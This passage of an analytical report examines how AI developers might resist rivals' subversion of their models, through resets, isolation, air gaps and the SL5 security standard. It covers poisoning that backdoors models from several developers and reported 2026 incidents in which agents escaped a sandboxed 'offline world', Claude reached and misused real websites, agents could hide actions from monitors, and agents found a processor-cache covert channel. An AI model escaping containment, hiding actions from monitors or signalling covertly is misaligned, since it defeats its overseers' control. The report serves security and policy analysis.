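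Using different models instead of copies makes shared backdoors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, and Draganov and colleagues found that one set of poisoned examples changed models from several developers. To avoid shared backdoors, a developer would need models with separate training data as well as separate designs.

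Adding copies also raises the chance of failure if each one is likely to be compromised. When each copy has a 40 per cent independent risk of compromise, instead of 10 per cent, the chance of failure rises from 40 per cent with one copy to 52 per cent with four and 62 per cent with ten. A developer that seriously suspects most of its systems therefore can't restore its confidence by consulting more of them.

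### What permanent suspicion costs

Constant resets interrupt work, and an agent that goes back to a saved copy loses whatever it has learned since. Wiping a compromised system on schedule may also erase the traces that would have revealed the attack or the attacker. The developer can save an image of the system before each reset for investigators to study later, but this makes every reset more expensive.

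Suspicion also leads a developer to overrule sound decisions. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 decisions result from subversion, and a reviewer blocks 4 of those 5 but also a tenth of the 95 sound ones. The reviewer will stop about 10 good decisions to stop 4 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if letting a bad decision through does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Such checks make sense for launching an attack or changing a model's training data, but probably not for routine work.

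A victim can also decide not to retaliate because it doubts its own judgement. In an earlier example, a developer had to be more than 75 per cent sure of a rival's guilt before retaliating. Suppose its investigating system gives a 90 per cent probability that the rival, B, attacked, but there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has subverted that system to frame an innocent party. The probability that B is guilty is then 72 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the developer does not retaliate.

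A rival that understands this can avoid punishment without controlling the investigating system. It only needs to leave signs that somebody might control it. This trick should work better the more publicly a developer declares that it trusts none of its own systems. But the same doubt makes the developer harder to fool with a false flag. The developer can limit the trick's effect by keeping the investigating system separate, resetting it more often than its other systems and having people check the raw evidence.

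### Less need to hit back

The main answer to the worry about hesitation is that a developer that can survive compromise has less need to retaliate. In the earlier example, an attack gains 10 against an expected penalty of 7.5. If self-doubt lowers the chance of retaliation from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected penalty drops to 6. But if resets cut the attacker's gain to 5, the attack is no longer worthwhile, even though the threat of punishment is weaker.

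Such a developer also has less reason to strike first, because more of what it has would survive an attack. It can wait for better evidence, ignore small provocations and avoid starting a conflict over an accident. None of this requires the rival to believe a threat or even to know that one exists.

This argument depends on whether the resets work. A developer that restores a poisoned copy every week has all the drawbacks of suspicion but doesn't reduce what the attacker gains. It may be worse off than one that never adopted the policy, since it hesitates to retaliate and is no harder to subvert. The argument is also weaker when one successful attack could decide a race, because a developer that recovers its model in a day may still have lost its lead for good.

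Resilience can also make a developer more willing to strike first, since clean copies protect it from retaliation as well as from unprovoked attack. In the first-strike example, clean copies might leave the developer with 20 after an attack but also raise the value of striking first from 60 to 75. It would then strike once the chance of an attack passed 0.31, compared with 0.4 for a developer that couldn't recover at all. Whether resilience calms a rivalry therefore depends partly on whether it helps a developer more when it is attacked first or when it attacks first.

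## Does cutting itself off make a rival safer?

Resetting a system removes an attacker that has already got in. A developer can also try to keep attackers out by isolating its AI system, which means cutting off the data, connections and exchanges that a rival could use to reach it. Like resetting, isolation is a form of deterrence by denial. But isolation also blocks useful things that would arrive through the same channels.

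### What a developer gives up

| Channel | What closing it blocks | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poison that a rival plants in new web text or in purchased examples | Recent facts and examples written by outside experts |
| Software and hardware suppliers | Programs, updates and chips that someone has tampered with | Security fixes, and chips it can't make itself |
| Live connections | Remote break-ins, and orders sent to a backdoor | Web searches, online tools, customers and remote staff |
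| Contact with other agents | Messages with hidden instructions, and text that passes on another model's traits | Trade, shared warnings and a chance to observe rivals |

Most of these channels are hard to close completely. Few AI developers manufacture their own chips, so a developer that distrusts its suppliers can inspect what they deliver but can't do without them. And a developer that stops collecting web text still has any poisoned text it collected earlier.

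Refusing software updates can create a new weakness. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, that let attackers run their own code on a computer by sending it malicious data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), repaired versions of Brotli came out after the disclosure. A developer that had stopped accepting updates would still have the flaw. The attack travels inside data, so an employee might also carry it into a disconnected system in a batch of training text.

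### When isolation is worth the price

Suppose openness is worth 10 to a developer in each period, isolation is worth 6, and a hidden compromise costs 100. If p is the chance of compromise in a period of openness, and isolation prevents every compromise, openness is better as long as

10 − 100 × p > 6,

which means as long as p is below 4 per cent. If isolation leaves some risk, it has to lower the chance of compromise by more than 4 percentage points to be worthwhile. A developer that could only reduce its risk from 5 to 2 per cent should stay open.

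The developer therefore needs an estimate of p, but hidden attacks leave little evidence for one. Suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 1 or 10 per cent. Its average estimate is then 5.5 per cent, which favours isolation. It checks its records for the past 20 periods, during which it was open, and finds no sign of a compromise. How much this should reassure it depends on how likely it was to notice one.

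| Chance of noticing a compromise | Estimate of p after 20 clean periods | Clean periods needed before openness is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% | 8 |
| 50% | 3.6% | 15 |
| 10% | 5.1% | 77 |
| 0 | 5.5% | no number is enough |

If attacks leave no trace, the records would look equally clean whether p was 1 or 10 per cent, so they give the developer no reason to change its original estimate. Whether it isolates itself will therefore depend on how nervous it already was. Either way, the records will stay clean and it won't find out if it was wrong.

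A developer can learn a little more by testing its own screening. If its staff plant 50 harmless test documents and the screening catches 30, it probably catches about 60 per cent of similar poisoned documents. If it has also caught 3 real poisoned documents, about 2 more probably got through. But a skilled rival would make its poisoned documents harder to spot than the test ones, so the estimate of 2 would be too low.

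### What the strictest standards require

Much of the work on sealing off AI systems has been about theft. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a report on protecting a model's weights (its parameters). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack and five levels of security. According to a May 2025 talk, *Security*, level 1 protects against amateurs at most, level 3 is meant to protect against criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state.

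RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the framework to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to attack these and notes that, unlike weights, they aren't stored in one file that a developer can lock away. They are spread across code, messages and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, so staff who go home every evening can still leak them after the computers are disconnected.

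In March 2026, a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies published a first draft of a detailed plan for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and it covers poisoning and sabotage as well as theft. It requires an air gap, meaning that the developer's network has no connection to any outside network. The most important models sit in enclaves inside that network, where only tested and approved programs can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so nobody can quickly copy a model out. Incoming data waits in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags.

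Working like this would be slow. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They would work in shielded rooms with no wireless devices and usually no windows, and two people with the highest clearance would always have to be present. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Chip makers would need years to add some of the security features. The task force therefore wants companies to prepare now, so that they could reach level 5 within six months of deciding to.

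Even then, the training data would remain a weak point. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best screening available is inadequate against sophisticated attackers and call for research to improve it. The innocent-looking poisoned data that Draganov and colleagues describe could probably pass through the staging area.

Companies may give up less by isolating themselves as they get close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such companies to get more of their value from using their models internally than from selling access to them. If that raised the value of isolation in the example from 6 to 8, the threshold would fall from 4 to 2 per cent. Companies would then find it easiest to cut themselves off when their rivals had most reason to worry about what they were building.

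### The retreats of 2026

No leading developer is known to have cut itself off to keep a rival out. The closest cases are from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI suspended some of their work to contain their own agents.

| Company | What it stopped or restricted | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside testing of unreleased models' hacking ability | 23 July | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of training by trial and reward | Summer | Mostly over by 31 August |
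| OpenAI | Some training | After the July breach | After two weeks, though its largest planned runs stayed on hold |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI | Access to the live internet during training | Before 20 September | No date set |
| Anthropic | Access to the live internet in internal tests | By 9 October | No date set |

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began checking old test records and found that Claude might have reached the internet. The outside tests resumed after a pause that Reuters put at several weeks. Under the new rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), test environments have no internet access by default, testers check that each one is sealed before they start, and a monitor ends the test if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

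OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It paused again in September after a model escaped from what the company calls an "offline world", a stored copy of the web where agents can practise browsing without touching real sites. The model got out on 20 September by exploiting an error in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI repaired its defences and resumed after 11 days, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. It still trains its leading models without the live internet, and lets agents communicate only with other authorised agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access",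 but that the company didn't describe those safeguards.

In October, Anthropic similarly restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had misused real websites during tests, and the restriction will stay until the company can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

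Both companies ended most of their complete stoppages within weeks but kept the restrictions on internet access. This makes sense if stopping work is expensive and a stored copy of the web is nearly as useful as the live one. OpenAI thinks it doesn't need the live internet for training or most testing, but UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) cautions that nobody yet knows how well the substitute works.

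The evidence on what companies give up for stricter security is rough. In August OpenAI wrote that it had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a campaign that began in April, before the incidents came to light, and its product teams paused most new features. Neither company had adopted a full air gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that an air gap would force research teams to work at the data centres themselves, and he doubted that it would be worthwhile for a company that did this alone.

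If all the leading companies isolated themselves together, none would fall behind the others. But each could then gain by secretly reconnecting, and the isolation would make it hard for the others to notice.

These cases probably understate how long a developer would have to stay cut off to protect itself from a rival. OpenAI could resume once it had repaired the leaks it knew about, but a rival would keep looking for new ones. The measures also mainly stop agents from getting out, whereas protection against subversion requires controlling the data that reaches them. OpenAI's stored copy of the web contains any poisoned data that was online when the company made it, but the copy doesn't change, so investigators can search it later.

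### What an air gap doesn't stop

Isolation doesn't remove an earlier compromise. An air gap may prevent a backdoor from receiving orders or sending out secrets, but a compromised model can keep making subtle errors in research without orders. The developer should therefore restore its systems from trusted copies, if it has any, before isolating them.

Isolation also keeps out people who might discover the compromise. Outside researchers exposed Stuxnet, and outsiders uncovered two of the intrusions by OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors.

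Attackers have also got into systems that had no internet connection. The plant at Natanz was offline, and Stuxnet first reached it on portable drives that people carried in. In a 2008 case described by William Lynn, someone plugged an infected drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious code spread to classified networks. A supposedly offline system may also be connected by mistake. In the tests that led to Anthropic's July disclosure, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open.

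After its September incident, OpenAI had teams of agents search its research environments for ways out. The agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages between supposedly separate agents through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent can change what is in the cache, and another can time how long data takes to load, reading a fast load as a 1 and a slow load as a 0. If a rival had subverted several of a developer's agents, they might coordinate this way without a network connection. More encouragingly, the agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from the monitors, according to OpenAI's statement as reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

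### How isolation looks to a rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how a state that tries to make itself safer can make its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm in response. He argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell defensive measures from preparations for attack. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and its choice of defensive measures is evidence that it is peaceful.

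Rivals can see that a developer has isolated itself, but they can't tell whether it did so for defense or to prepare an attack. A disconnected system can't hack anyone while it stays disconnected, and a developer that seals in its own agents, as OpenAI did, also makes accidental attacks on others less likely. But isolation also hides what a developer is building and protects it from retaliation, so a developer planning an attack has good reasons to isolate itself too.

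Suppose a rival thinks that one developer in ten is secretly building a system that would give it a decisive advantage. Suppose also that 90 per cent of these secret builders would isolate themselves, compared with 30 per cent of other developers. Seeing a developer isolate itself should then raise the rival's estimate of the chance that it is a secret builder from 10 to 25 per cent. In the earlier example of preventive attack, a rival with an effective weapon would attack openly once its suspicion passed 20 per cent. A developer that isolated itself only for protection could therefore provoke the attack it feared.

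If every developer followed the same security standard, rivals could infer nothing about a developer's intentions from its isolation, and the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. Developers that expect to need isolation might therefore do better to adopt it together, early and on a published schedule, than suddenly in a crisis.

A common standard would remove this cause for suspicion, but it wouldn't replace the inspections, shared logs and routine contacts that help rivals reassure each other. Anthropic's summer halt interrupted such contact on a small scale, when outside testers stopped measuring the hacking ability of its unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly, but rivals would have had trouble checking the same explanation from a hostile company.

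### Closing some channels and not others

A developer can choose something between full openness and full isolation. Suppose that partial isolation is worth 9 a period and halves the risk of compromise, while full isolation is still worth 6 but, because closed systems leak, leaves a tenth of the risk. After subtracting the expected cost of a compromise, the options are worth:

| Option | If p is 1% | If p is 5% | If p is 10% |
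|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Partly isolated | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Fully isolated | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5 |

Partial isolation is best when p is between 2 and 7.5 per cent. That range includes 5.5 per cent, where p stays if attacks leave no trace, so partial isolation suits a developer that can't find out how much danger it is in. However, the example assumes that a rival doesn't move its attacks to the channels still open. If it does, partial isolation may remove much less than half of the risk.

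A developer could buy training data from suppliers it knows and wait several months before using new web text, to give others time to discover any poison in it. Waiting would help only against poison that somebody eventually notices, and the model's knowledge would always be a few months out of date.

A one-way link is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An isolated developer could publish warnings and fingerprints of its logs over an outgoing link without giving a rival a way in. It could also receive new text over an incoming link without giving a thief a way to send secrets out. A developer that fears both sabotage and theft can't rely on either link alone, so Thiergart and colleagues combine screening of incoming data with limits on what can leave.

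Rivals could also keep a narrow channel open for crises. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line that carried written messages instead of speech. Two AI developers could agree on 16 numbered messages, such as "we have stopped our agents" or "we did not order this", and have people read them before any AI system does. A rival can't hide poisoned text in a number from 1 to 16, although it can still lie. The developers would have to set up the channel before a crisis, along with a way to prove who sent each message, because a forged message could do great damage.

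Such a channel can carry only what the operators know, so OpenAI could not have used one to warn Hugging Face during the July attack.
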